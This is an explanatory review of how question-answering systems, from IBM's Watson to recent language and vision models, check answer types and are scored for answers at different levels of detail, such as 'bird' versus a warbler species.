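Watson had 14 TyCor components, which used different sources but followed the same four steps. Kalyanpur and colleagues describe one in detail. It relied on DBpedia, a knowledge base compiled from Wikipedia, and YAGO, a tree of more than 100,000 types.

The component first matched the candidate, which was only a string, to a Wikipedia page. This step, a form of entity linking, was the most error-prone. In a test on 20,000 links from Wikipedia, precision was about 75%. The matches included the right page 94% of the time, but there were at least 13 matches on average. A bad match can change the candidate's type. For example, Wikipedia redirected "Eliza Doolittle (character)" to the play *Pygmalion*, so a correct answer to a clue about a character could be given the types of a play.

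Next, the component retrieved the types of the matched page. DBpedia's types are often very narrow, such as companies established in a particular year, so the component moved up the type hierarchy until it reached an ordinary type such as "company". If the source had a wrong type for the page, the component used it anyway. If the source had no entry for the candidate, the score was normally zero, meaning "unknown".

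The component also had to map the clue's type word to types in the tree, and many words have several meanings. In *Jeopardy!* clues, "star" meant a film star about 75% of the time and an astronomical object otherwise. A program that always assumed a film star would look for the wrong type of answer in about a quarter of these clues.

Finally, the component compared the two types and scored how well they matched. The examples in the table use a clue that asks for a "warbler" and assume a tree that puts warblers and thrushes at the same level under one parent.

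| How the candidate's type relates to the clue's type | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same or narrower | 1.0 | golden-winged warbler |
| A sibling under the same parent | 0.5 | thrush |
| Broader | 0.3 | bird |
| Incompatible | −1.0 | a country |

Two weaker kinds of relation scored 0.25. If a candidate had several types, the component kept the highest score. The researchers set these values by hand after running many test cases. They derived the incompatible pairs from about 200 rules, such as the rule that nothing is both a person and a country.

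Kalyanpur and colleagues admit that giving a score of 0.3 to a broader type may seem counter-intuitive. They kept the rule because it sometimes rescued a correct answer after an error in matching or in the source, and because some clues ask for the type of a named thing. The drawback is that "bird" gets some credit even when the clue asks for a warbler.

### What a type check misses

A type check is good at catching wrong-type answers, such as a musician when the clue asks for a country. It is much worse at catching class answers, because type words are often broad. If a clue says "this bird has yellow patches on its wings", the type word "bird" fits the class answer "warbler", the specific answer "golden-winged warbler" and the wrong answer "penguin" equally well.

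TyCor's components had to accept a candidate that was either an instance or a subclass of the type word because, as Welty and colleagues point out, ordinary language doesn't distinguish between individuals and classes. If they had required an individual, they would have rejected castling, which is a kind of manoeuvre. To reject "warbler" when a clue asked for a species, a check would need a source that recorded which names are species and which are larger groups.

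Kalyanpur and colleagues took Watson's top ten candidates for 1,615 clues and marked by hand whether each one matched the clue's type word. Some clues had more than one type word, which brought the total to 25,991 pairs of candidate and type word, and 8,607 of these matched. If one candidate in ten was the correct answer, correct answers account for at most about 2,600 of the matches, and at least about 6,000, or 70%, were wrong answers of the right type. The researchers didn't count how many of these wrong answers were class answers.

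The components also made many mistakes on the type question itself. The YAGO component agreed with the human marks on 76.9% of pairs, and the other two tested components scored 76.1% and 73.3%. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 67%, the share of pairs that didn't match.

### The effect on Watson's accuracy

Even such imperfect checks helped. Welty and colleagues ran several versions of Watson on 3,500 *Jeopardy!* clues it hadn't seen before. The full system was the one that played on television. The "lite" system scored answers using only the type checks and the scores from its search for candidates.

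| Treatment of answer types | Lite system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| No type checks | 50.0% | 65.5% |
| One component, as a score | 53.8% | 67.9% |
| The same component, as a hard filter | 45.9% | 55.3% |
| All TyCor components, as scores | 58.5% | 70.4% |

All the components together raised the full system's accuracy from 65.5% to 70.4%, a gain of 4.9 percentage points, or about 170 more correct answers. The relative gain is about 7.5% by these figures, though the paper gives 7.2%. They also made Watson's confidence more useful. On the 70% of clues where the full system was most confident, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.4%, passing IBM's 85% target for expert play.

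The 4.9 points are the net effect of every change that type scores made to the ranking of candidates, not the share of Watson's errors that were class answers or wrong-type answers. They may understate the value of the type word, because the version without type checks still used that word as a search term.

Kalyanpur and colleagues ran a similar test with three components on 3,508 clues. Separately, the components added 3.0, 1.5 and 1.8 points to the full system, but together they added only 3.4. The components evidently fixed many of the same errors, so adding more type checks has diminishing returns.

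### Why the hard filter did so badly

The filter and the single score in the table both used IBM's old labelling program. The program added 2.4 points to the full system when used as a score, but took away 10.2 points when used as a filter that deleted every candidate it didn't recognise as the right type. The filter test only simulated the older design, because Watson's search engine couldn't search by type label. The researchers generated candidates in the usual way and then filtered them, which kept everything else the same.

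A filter makes two kinds of changes. Let *A* be the system's accuracy without it. Let *d* be the share of correct answers that the filter deletes, and *g* the share of wrong answers that it turns into correct ones by deleting a wrong candidate that had ranked first. Then:

accuracy with the filter = *A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*g*

The filter helps only if *g*/*d* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). For a system with 30% accuracy, *g* must be more than 0.43 times *d*. At 65.5%, the full system's accuracy, it must be more than 1.9 times *d*. The threshold rises because a more accurate system has more correct answers that a filter can spoil and fewer wrong ones that it can fix.

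In a related explanation, Welty and colleagues say that a strong system has enough other evidence to overrule a mistaken type score but can't recover a candidate that a filter has deleted. They couldn't show that scoring was better than filtering until Watson's overall accuracy reached about 50%, and they consider a filter reasonable for systems below that level.

### Type prediction with language models

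Several papers from 2026 use explicit answer types with language models, mostly for questions about knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Watson's full comparison with a current language model that answers in free text.

The most detailed results come from Shan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering*. They trained a small language model to predict a question's answer type, such as person, film or location. Their system looks up which relations in the graph can lead to that type, then searches outward from the entity in the question, allowing only those relations as the last step. If it can't predict a usable type, it searches without one.

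Here the type constraint worked best when the system applied it early. When the researchers filtered by type only after the search, the share of questions with a correct top answer fell from 92.3% to 86.4% on the WebQSP benchmark and from 76.5% to 59.1% on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. The unconstrained search had to discard most of its paths, and the filter couldn't recover any correct ones among them.

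The conditions were very different from Watson's, which may be why the results seem to conflict. *Jeopardy!* writers could use almost any word as a type, and IBM's labels covered less than half of the clues. In the graph that Shan and colleagues used, all but about 0.3% of the relevant relations had complete type information. Early filtering is much safer when the types are this reliable, although the typed search still found no correct answer for about 6% of the questions in WebQSP and 11% in ComplexWebQuestions.

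Wrong answers of the right type were a problem here too. If a question asks for the official language of the country where someone was born, the type "language" rules out countries and awards but not other languages. Shan and colleagues added a second stage, in which a language model rechecks the candidates against the whole question.

Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, compared a type check with a more specific check, using a graph of biomedical facts. For questions about which compounds treat a disease, removing candidates of the wrong type raised precision from 0.66 to 0.70. A second set of questions also excluded compounds that cause a certain side effect. Checking both conditions raised precision from 0.17 to 0.62, mostly because of the side-effect check. Kitzelmann made the candidate lists by adding wrong answers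 to the correct ones, so the sizes of these gains are little evidence of how much the checks would help real models.

*SAGA* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the answer type with a separate model call before querying a knowledge graph. The call returns a short name for the type and, where possible, its Wikidata identifier, so Wikidata editors' confusion between instances and subclasses could affect this step.

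Graders can also use predicted types. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a paper on processing long texts more efficiently, scores replies by guessing the answer type from the question word and keeping only phrases of that type. For one of its models on one question set, taking the first phrase of the guessed type scored 35.0, compared with 12.3 for a rule that ignored types. Taking the last phrase of the guessed type scored 10.0.

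## Text experiments that accept answers at several levels of detail

Type checks miss many class answers. Another approach is to include the broader answers in the benchmark and decide in advance how much credit each one gets. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) did this for text questions in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. Several later experiments build on their method, GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels").

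### An ordered list of reference answers

Every entry in an ordinary alias list earns the same credit. Suppose a question asks where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama is headquartered, and the reference answers are "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican". "London" is also correct, but adding it to the list would earn it the same credit as "The Barbican". GRANOLA instead orders the answers from fine to coarse, with the Barbican at level 1, London at level 2 and the UK at level 3.

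The grader looks for the finest level at which the reply matches, which means that its token F1 with an answer at that level exceeds a threshold. If *i* is the number of that level, the reply gets two scores:

accuracy = 1 if the reply matches at any level, and 0 otherwise

informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), or 0 if nothing matches

The parameter λ controls how quickly the credit falls. If λ is 0, every level earns full credit. If λ is 0.5, the first three levels earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

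One question in the benchmark, "Who is August von Hayek's child?", has two reference answers, "Friedrich Hayek" and "an economist". The table gives the scores of five replies with λ set to 0.5.

| Reply | Level matched | GRANOLA accuracy | Informativeness | Score if the test requires the canonical name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friedrich Hayek" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "an economist" | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
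| "an academic" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ludwig von Mises" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | none | left out | 0 | 0 |

"An economist" is a class answer, and each of the three scores treats it differently. With λ at 1, its informativeness would be 0.37 instead of 0.61. "An academic" is also true of Hayek but gets no credit because it isn't on the list of accepted answers.

Some coarse answers in GRANOLA are larger places rather than classes. London, for example, contains the Barbican but is not a category that the Barbican belongs to. Six of the benchmark's 16 question templates are about where something is or where an event happened, so its results mix the two kinds of answer.

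### Where the coarser answers came from

Yona and colleagues started from the test questions of EntityQuestions, a benchmark of questions made from Wikidata facts using fixed templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They dropped templates whose answers were already coarse, such as those asking for a continent, and kept only questions with a single reference answer.

For each remaining question, a program looked up the entities in the question and answer and fetched Wikidata's short description of each, such as "Bengali poet and dramatist" for Michael Madhusudan Dutta. PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, then received the question, the answer and the descriptions, and listed answers from most to least specific. The researchers used descriptions because a knowledge base can store many facts about a person, and most of them, such as a poet's shoe size, would make odd answers.

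The lookup step caused errors. In about 30% of cases a name matched several Wikidata entries, and the program took the one with the lowest identifier. This rule correctly picks Germany's capital over the towns called Berlin in Maryland and Massachusetts, but for "Who performed Orbit?" it picked a defunct motorcycle manufacturer. The researchers therefore used a language model to check whether each description fitted its question, and removed 1,409 examples as a result. All the cleaning steps together affected 2,378 rows, about 16% of the data. The finished benchmark, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each.

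The researchers checked 124 of these questions and their 358 answers by hand. Every answer was factually correct, but in 6% of cases an answer was so broad that it was trivial, and in 9% the order was wrong. For the owner of a stadium in Utah, the list was "Southern Utah University", "a public university", "a public university in Utah". This kind of error affects informativeness but not accuracy. With λ at 0.5, "a public university" scores 0.61 and the more precise "a public university in Utah" scores 0.37.

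The levels also mean different things in different questions, because the number of levels PaLM 2-L wrote was not fixed. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) rescaled every list to run from 1 (finest) to 4 (coarsest) and found "England" 487 times, at positions from 1 to 4. The same reply can therefore get a different informativeness score depending on how many finer answers the model wrote above it.

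### Answering with what several samples share

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a method for setting how detailed a model's answer is. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the replies can differ. A language model then combines the replies into the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or returns "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

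For example, when asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave replies that included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three are wrong, but they agree on the year, and DRAG would return "1958". If the replies to a question about a birthplace are Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, it should return "Germany". Taking more samples, or sampling with more randomness, tends to produce more disagreement and therefore coarser answers.

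The researchers tested DRAG on two sizes of PaLM 2. For the medium-sized PaLM 2-M, the table compares DRAG with ordinary decoding, in which the model gives its single most likely reply. The first row is approximate because it comes from subtracting the other rounded figures from 100%.

| Result | Ordinary decoding | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the finest reference answer | about 45% | about 37% |
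| Matches only a coarser answer | 5% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | about 0% | 7% |
| Matches nothing | 50% | about 36% |

GRANOLA accuracy leaves out "I don't know" replies. On these figures, DRAG's accuracy is about 40% (37 of 93) if only the finest answer counts and 61% (57 of 93) if any level counts. Yona and colleagues report a difference of this kind as an average gain of nearly 20 points. It compares two scoring rules applied to the same replies, not DRAG with ordinary decoding. When any level counts, DRAG scores about 11 points higher than ordinary decoding (61% against 50%). If a test requires the finest answer and counts every question, DRAG lowers the score from about 45% to 37%.

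DRAG's effect on informativeness is less clear than its effect on accuracy. Yona and colleagues report that DRAG improved both, whereas prompts that merely allowed "I don't know" raised accuracy but made replies less informative overall. However, DRAG loses some specific correct answers and gains a larger number of coarse ones, so its average informativeness depends on λ. If every coarse match in the table were at level 2, the average would rise from 0.48 to 0.49 with λ at 0.5, but fall from 0.47 to 0.44 with λ at 1.

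### Specific answers that are wrong

With ordinary decoding, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave them. Of PaLM 2-L's replies, 49.5% matched the finest reference answer, 5.6% matched only a coarser one and 44.9% matched none. When it failed, it usually gave a specific wrong answer rather than a class. A strict grader would therefore lower this model's score by only 5.6 points for coarse answers on the reference list, and that figure includes coarser places as well as class answers.

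A grader based on similarity of meaning would have missed the replies that matched only a less detailed reference answer. The researchers used BLEURT, a trained model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, to compare each reply with the most detailed reference answer. Replies that matched that answer averaged 0.83, while those that matched only a less detailed one averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.26 for replies that matched none.

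Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, found that newer open models also give too much detail. They asked for the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people, and accepted correct answers at any level of detail. They then cut the date replies to the year and rescored them. The table also includes their retest of DRAG with 20 samples per question. All figures are accuracy, and here "I don't know" counts against the model.

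| Model | Dates, ordinary | Dates, cut to the year | Dates, DRAG | Places, ordinary | Places, DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% | 23.3% | 44.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% | 71.4% | 40.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 62.9% | 59.5% | 54.3% |

More than a third of Ministral's date replies had the right year but were marked wrong. Most of these presumably had the wrong day or month, though the grader also rejects any detail finer than the reference. DRAG recovered some of this partial knowledge for Qwen and Gemma but not for Ministral. An even smaller model, LFM2.5-1.2B, did slightly worse with DRAG on both dates and places, partly because it sometimes repeated the prompt instead of combining the answers. DRAG evidently needs a model that can reliably combine the answers.

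Ellinger and colleagues offer weaker evidence from four question-answering benchmarks. Their Granuscore program rates text from 0 to 100, with higher scores for coarser text. Wrong replies averaged 66.0 and correct ones 69.6, so the wrong replies were slightly more specific. But the reference answers were also much more specific for the questions models got wrong, averaging 45.8 against 59.4 for the questions they got right. Harder questions may require more detailed answers, so the difference between wrong and correct replies doesn't establish that excess detail caused the errors.

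Coarse replies are also rare when the question states the level of detail. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, wrote such questions about 2,150 facts and put them to 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their LLM judge labelled replies "partially" if they were correct at a different level of detail. This label and the one for unattempted or unverifiable replies together covered less than 5% of responses, and the main analysis excluded both. When the researchers instead gave "partially" replies enough weight to pass, the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro knew without step-by-step reasoning rose from 72.4% to 74.3%, and the share for GPT-5 rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. These small gains cover replies that were too detailed as well as those that were too coarse.

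### Rare entities

DRAG helped most with obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by the Wikipedia page views of the entity in each question. As popularity fell, PaLM 2-L's standard accuracy with DRAG dropped steeply, but its GRANOLA accuracy levelled off. Ordinary decoding didn't show this pattern. The researchers conclude that the model contained some information about even very rare entities, but in less detail.

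Guessing could explain part of this result, as they acknowledge. A model that knows nothing about a particular person with a Russian-sounding name can guess "Russia" as the birthplace and will often be right, but it is much less likely to guess the city correctly. A correct coarse answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct specific one.

Calderon and colleagues add the possibility that the model has stored the specific fact but can't retrieve it. To test storage, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. It passed for 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. They then tested recall by asking about the stored facts without the passage, in several wordings. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model reliably recalled only 63.3%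 of the rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. So a model that gives a class answer about an obscure person may still have stored the name.

### True but trivial answers

The main objection to accepting coarse answers is that some of them require no knowledge. One GRANOLA-EQ question is which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton. The reference answers are "Lyric Street Records" and "a music label", and the second only repeats the answer type named in the question. A model could answer "a music label" to every question of this form and be marked correct whenever the reference list included that answer.

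Yona and colleagues define an answer as trivial if someone could produce it from the question template alone, without knowing which entity the question is about. "Earth" is trivial for "Where was [X] born?", but "an economist" is not trivial for "Who is [X]'s child?" because nothing in the question suggests economics. The researchers told PaLM 2-L to stop before it reached trivial answers, and they deleted any that appeared on a fixed list, such as "person" and "university". The 6% found in their manual check remained after both steps. The informativeness score doesn't distinguish trivial answers from others at the same level. When λ is 0.5, "a music label" and "an economist" both score 0.61 because both are at level 2.

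Ellinger and Groh measured how much this matters for models they trained to choose their own level of detail. For questions about dates and places, they sampled 20 replies and found the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on. They then trained the model to give that value directly, or to answer "I don't know" if there was no such value. They also trained on a small number of GRANOLA-EQ questions, using the finest answer the model could reliably tell apart from wrong ones.

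The training also changed how the models answered other kinds of questions. When asked who the actor Paul Gross is married to, Qwen originally wrongly named Katharine Ross. After training, it answered "a Canadian actress and producer", which is true of his wife, Martha Burns. Qwen's accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, all excluded from training, rose from 20.3% to 52.8%.

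The researchers then compared each reply with a fixed trivial answer, such as "an author" or "a record label". An LLM judge found that 19.2% of the trained Qwen's replies were correct but no more specific than the trivial answer, compared with none of the original model's. More than half of Qwen's 32.5-point gain in accuracy therefore came from replies that gave no information beyond the question. The share of replies that were correct and more specific than the trivial answer rose less, from 20.3% to 32.8%. Trivial replies were much less common in the other three models, at 1.7% to 5.1%.

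One remedy is to score an answer by how far it narrows the possibilities. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, criticise GRANOLA's informativeness because it only ranks answers to the same question. Their own measure estimates how many entities fit a claim, such as how many people were born in London. Ellinger and Groh use a similar idea for dates and places:

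value of a correct answer = log(initial uncertainty / remaining uncertainty) / log(initial uncertainty / uncertainty at the finest level)

For dates, the initial uncertainty is 1,000 years and the finest level is one day. A correct year leaves an uncertainty of one year, so it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. A correct century scores 0.18. For places, a correct country scores 0.51 and a correct continent 0.18. An answer that narrows nothing scores 0, as a trivial answer should.

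They also subtract 1 point for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know", whereas GRANOLA's informativeness metric gives 0 for both. This choice can reverse a result. Training improved the score on places for three of the four models when wrong answers were penalized, but lowered it for all four when they weren't.

The same trade-off arises in longer texts. Goren and colleagues split a model's response into separate claims and replace each uncertain claim with a vaguer one that the model is more confident about. Across five models and two benchmarks, this gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting the uncertain claims. *InFact* (2025) describes training in the opposite direction, towards the most informative answer that is still correct. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which also adjusts the precision of individual claims, warns that weak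 systems could appear trustworthy "through vagueness alone". It recommends reporting both how much detail a system keeps and how well the evidence supports its claims.

Vagueness can also change which model appears better. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) group a model's sampled answers and write a less precise claim that covers enough of them to meet a chosen error rate. They report that, with this method, a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But they had changed the grading instructions so that the judge didn't penalise general answers. Many of the vaguer claims would not have counted as correct under SimpleQA's original definitions.

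## Image experiments in which models name the class instead of the entity

Language models in the text experiments rarely gave broad answers unless a method such as DRAG made them. Models give such answers far more often in some tests that ask them to name things in photographs. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on 3,500 questions about images in nine categories, from nature and architecture to logos and famous people. Most questions ask only for the name of what the picture shows, and an explicit rule counts broad answers as wrong, such as "dog" for a picture of a Bichon Frise. The researchers' main reason for the rule is that a model could otherwise avoid the test by giving safe, vague answers.

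The questions don't always specify the required level of detail. One asks for a product's exact name and model number, but another asks only "What bird is in the picture?" Its reference answer is "Chestnut Shortwing", a species, while the reference answer to a similar question about a flower is "Freesia", a genus. Zhou and colleagues partly compensated by telling the models to give as much detail as possible. This makes an unclear question a less likely explanation for the answer "flower".

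The LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, but not the picture. Its instructions are clearer than SimpleQA's about class answers: an answer coarser than the reference is incorrect, and one that is equally detailed or finer can be correct. But without the picture, the judge can't check whether the extra detail in a finer answer is true. In the prompt's example, the reference is "High winds" and the judge should accept an answer suggesting a tornado or a hurricane.

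People checked 160 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with three, an agreement rate of 98.1%. With a sample of this size, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.4%. The check covered all kinds of answers, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many were class answers, so the 98.1% doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on class answers specifically.

### What WorldVQA found

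Zhou and colleagues report that models often answered with class names such as "flower" in the nature and culture categories, and they describe both categories as significant weaknesses. They give no rate for these answers. Their scores support the claim of weakness better for culture than for nature. All 16 models had a lower F-score on culture than overall, but only eight did on nature.

The published scores don't show how often models name the class instead of the entity, because class answers and wrong names both count as incorrect. Gemini 3 Pro answered 47.4% of questions correctly and 52.0% incorrectly, and left 0.6% unattempted. Class answers could be any share of the 52.0%.

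The missing count also affects the paper's finding on overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer and concluded that all of them were severely overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases. But some of the measured overconfidence may come from the grading rule. A model can be justifiably 99% confident that a picture shows a flower, but if the judge marks "flower" wrong, the calibration measure counts that confidence as a mistake.

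No model reached 50% when the benchmark came out in early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro led with 47.4% and Kimi K2.5 came second with 46.3%, according to Kimi Team's *Introducing WorldVQA*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 28.0%. Moonshot AI developed both Kimi and the benchmark.

Later models have passed 50%. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* reports 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro and 44.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, reports 56.7% for Claude Fable 5, 51.0% for Kimi K3 and 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a variant called ForceAnswer. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, since GPT-5.5 scores 34.6% in ByteDance's table and 38.5% in Moonshot's. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026) also lists a score of 58.1% from the company StepFun, and one of 49.4% from a test that allowed tools. The settings differ too much for a reliable single ranking, and none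 of the scores are broken down into class answers and other errors.

### Sorting answers into six categories

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) counted answers that named the class instead of the entity. They built on a 2025 benchmark by Conti and colleagues, which asked models to name the main object in a picture without a list of options. According to Angheben and colleagues, that study found that models tended to give labels such as "flower" instead of "daisy". Prompting them to be more specific helped, but also produced more wrong answers.

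Two of the earlier benchmark's measures can give almost opposite results. One checks whether the label's text appears in the answer, and the other has a language model judge the answer. On pictures of cars and aircraft, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.0 on the text measure but 76.7 on the judged one, the highest judged score in the comparison. A model could get scores like these by answering "car" or "aeroplane" every time. But text matching also rejects correct labels that are worded differently, so the gap doesn't only reflect answers that name the class.

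Angheben and colleagues instead used an LLM judge, Llama 3 72B, to sort each answer into one of six categories. The table shows their categories and scores, with the golden-winged warbler as the example.

| Category | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "blue-winged warbler" | left out |
| Abstain | "I don't know" | 1 |
| Generic | "bird" | 2 |
| Less specific | "warbler" | 3 |
| Specific | "Vermivora chrysoptera" | 4 |
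| More specific | "female golden-winged warbler" | 4 |

"Generic" and "less specific" answers both name a class instead of the entity. The judge, a Llama model, separates them by whether the class is close to the target or much broader, whereas hierarchical precision and recall would use a fixed tree. A second judge, Qwen3-30B, assigned the same label as the Llama judge for 90% to 92% of answers, but a smaller Llama model did so for only 69% to 75%.

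The categories give two measures:

correctness = 1 − (number of wrong answers / number of answers)

specificity = average of (score / 4) over all answers that aren't wrong

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, 60 generic, 10 less specific and 20 specific. Its correctness is 0.90. The 90 answers that aren't wrong earn 60 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 20 × 4 = 230 points out of a possible 360, so its specificity is 0.64. Its strict accuracy, which counts only specific and more specific answers, is 0.20.

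"Correctness" here means only that the answer isn't wrong, so "I don't know" counts as correct. Angheben and colleagues also take the harmonic mean of correctness and specificity, which is 0.75 in this example. Very different models can get the same combined score. A model that answers "bird" for every bird has a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5. A model that names the right species half the time and a wrong species the other half has a correctness of 0.5 and a specificity of 1. Both get 0.67, although the first has a strict accuracy of 0 and the second has 0.50.

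### How often one model answered too broadly

Angheben and colleagues tested Qwen2.5VL-7B, an openly available model that reasons in text before answering, on two groups of pictures. The "fine-grained" group contains flowers, food and pets. The "very fine-grained" group contains cars and aircraft, with labels as detailed as a car's make, model and year.

On cars and aircraft, 74.5% of the model's answers were generic and another 12.8% were less specific, so 87.3% named the class instead of the entity. The model's strict accuracy was 4.0%, but a grader that accepted any true category would have given it 91.3%. On flowers, food and pets, 43.7% of answers named the class. Strict accuracy was 39.5%, and the more lenient grader would have given 83.2%.

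These rates are much higher than the 5.6% of PaLM 2-L's text replies that matched only a coarser reference answer. The wording of the task probably explains part of the difference. Angheben and colleagues' basic prompt was "Classify the image", followed by instructions to reason and give a single label. It doesn't specify what type of answer is wanted, so "car" is reasonable even if the stored label names a particular car model. The figures don't measure how often the same AI model would answer "car" if asked for the make, model and year.

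### Whether the model knew the specific name

To find out whether the broad answers came from a lack of knowledge, Angheben and colleagues had the model answer 64 times for each picture and kept the best answer. This raised strict accuracy from 39.5% to 74.2% on flowers, food and pets, and from 4.0% to 32.5% on cars and aircraft. They concluded that the model knew enough to answer much more precisely.

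The best of 64 answers is weak evidence by itself, because the judge used the reference answer to choose it. A model that picked at random from 40 plausible dog breeds would have about an 80% chance of naming the right one at least once in 64 tries. Identifying which answer was right would still require the answer key.

Other results from the same study are better evidence. The table shows strict accuracy for each set of pictures. "Be specific" means the researchers added those words to the prompt. "Bird-trained" is a version of the model that they trained on only 3,000 photographs of birds to give more specific answers. Every column except the last is based on a single answer per picture.

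| Pictures | Original | "Be specific" | Bird-trained | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 47.3% | 63.7% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Food | 33.3% | 39.8% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| Pets | 37.8% | 50.1% | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| Aircraft | 6.7% | 23.5% | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| Cars | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 12.9% |

After training on photographs of birds, the model named the right aircraft in 48.4% of single answers, up from 6.7%. Bird photographs can't teach a model the names of aircraft, so it must already have been able to recognise many of them. For flowers and aircraft, the trained model got about as many right in one attempt as the original did in its best of 64, so luck can't explain most of the improvement on those two subjects.

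For cars, by contrast, the best of 64 answers scored 12.9%, but the trained model scored only 4.0%. Many of the successes among the 64 answers may have been lucky guesses at details such as the year.

Strict accuracy counts "more specific" answers as correct, and these made up 13.6% of the trained model's answers about flowers. The judge wasn't given the pictures, so it couldn't check the added detail.

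Angheben and colleagues also found cases in which the original model mentioned a more specific label in its reasoning but gave a broader one as its answer. There may have been good reason to doubt the more specific label. The researchers don't report how common these cases were.

### The cost of more specific answers

A model that names a species instead of answering "bird" may name the wrong one. The table shows how several methods changed Qwen2.5VL-7B's answers. "Right" covers specific and more specific answers, and the remaining answers are abstentions.

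| Method | Flowers, food and pets: right | Class answer | Wrong | Cars and aircraft: right | Class answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.5% | 43.7% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 87.3% | 8.1% |
| "Be specific" prompt | 51.2% | 28.6% | 16.8% | 12.8% | 74.9% | 11.0% |
| Training on worked examples | 66.8% | 13.6% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 62.6% | 14.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.8% | 21.2% | 21.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% | 16.7% |
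| SpeciaRL | 69.0% | 15.8% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 59.3% | 14.5% |

Adding "Be specific" to the prompt raised the share of right answers on flowers, food and pets by 11.7 points and the share of wrong answers by only 1.4. Wrong answers rose from 6.7% to 14.0% for aircraft but fell from 9.4% to 8.0% for cars. A stronger prompt, which told the model always to give the most specific label it could and never to abstain, increased wrong answers on flowers, food and pets to 23.6%.

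Strict grading encourages guessing in training as well as in tests. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If only the exact label is rewarded, "bird" gets the same reward as a wrong species, so training does not favor the general answer when the model is unsure.

Angheben and colleagues' method, SpeciaRL, sets a separate standard for each picture. The model gives ten answers, a judge sorts them into the six categories, and the best category becomes the standard. Answers that reach it score 1 and the others score 0. Wrong answers always score 0, and a "more specific" answer doesn't raise the standard above "specific".

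Suppose a model is shown a picture of a golden-winged warbler and answers "bird" seven times, "warbler" twice and "blue-winged warbler" once. If only the exact label earned a reward, all ten answers would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from the picture. SpeciaRL rewards the two "warbler" answers because they are the best of the ten. If one answer were "golden-winged warbler", only that answer would earn the reward, so a single lucky guess can still set the standard higher than the model can reliably reach.

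SpeciaRL largely avoided the trade-off on flowers, food and pets, where right answers rose by 29.5 points and wrong answers stayed at about 15%. It did not do so on cars and aircraft, where wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%, about the same as with training on worked examples. Most answers on cars and aircraft still named a class, but one closer to the right answer. Answers classed as generic fell from 74.5% to 5.1%, while those classed as less specific rose from 12.8% to 54.2%.

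A simpler reward did almost as well. It gave 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for a less specific one and 0.5 for a generic one, regardless of the model's other answers. On flowers, food and pets, its combined score was 0.878, compared with 0.883 for SpeciaRL, and it led to fewer wrong answers (12.6%). Most of SpeciaRL's advantage over the all-or-nothing reward may therefore come from giving class answers some credit, not from adjusting the standard for each picture.

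### Matching off-list answers to the nearest label

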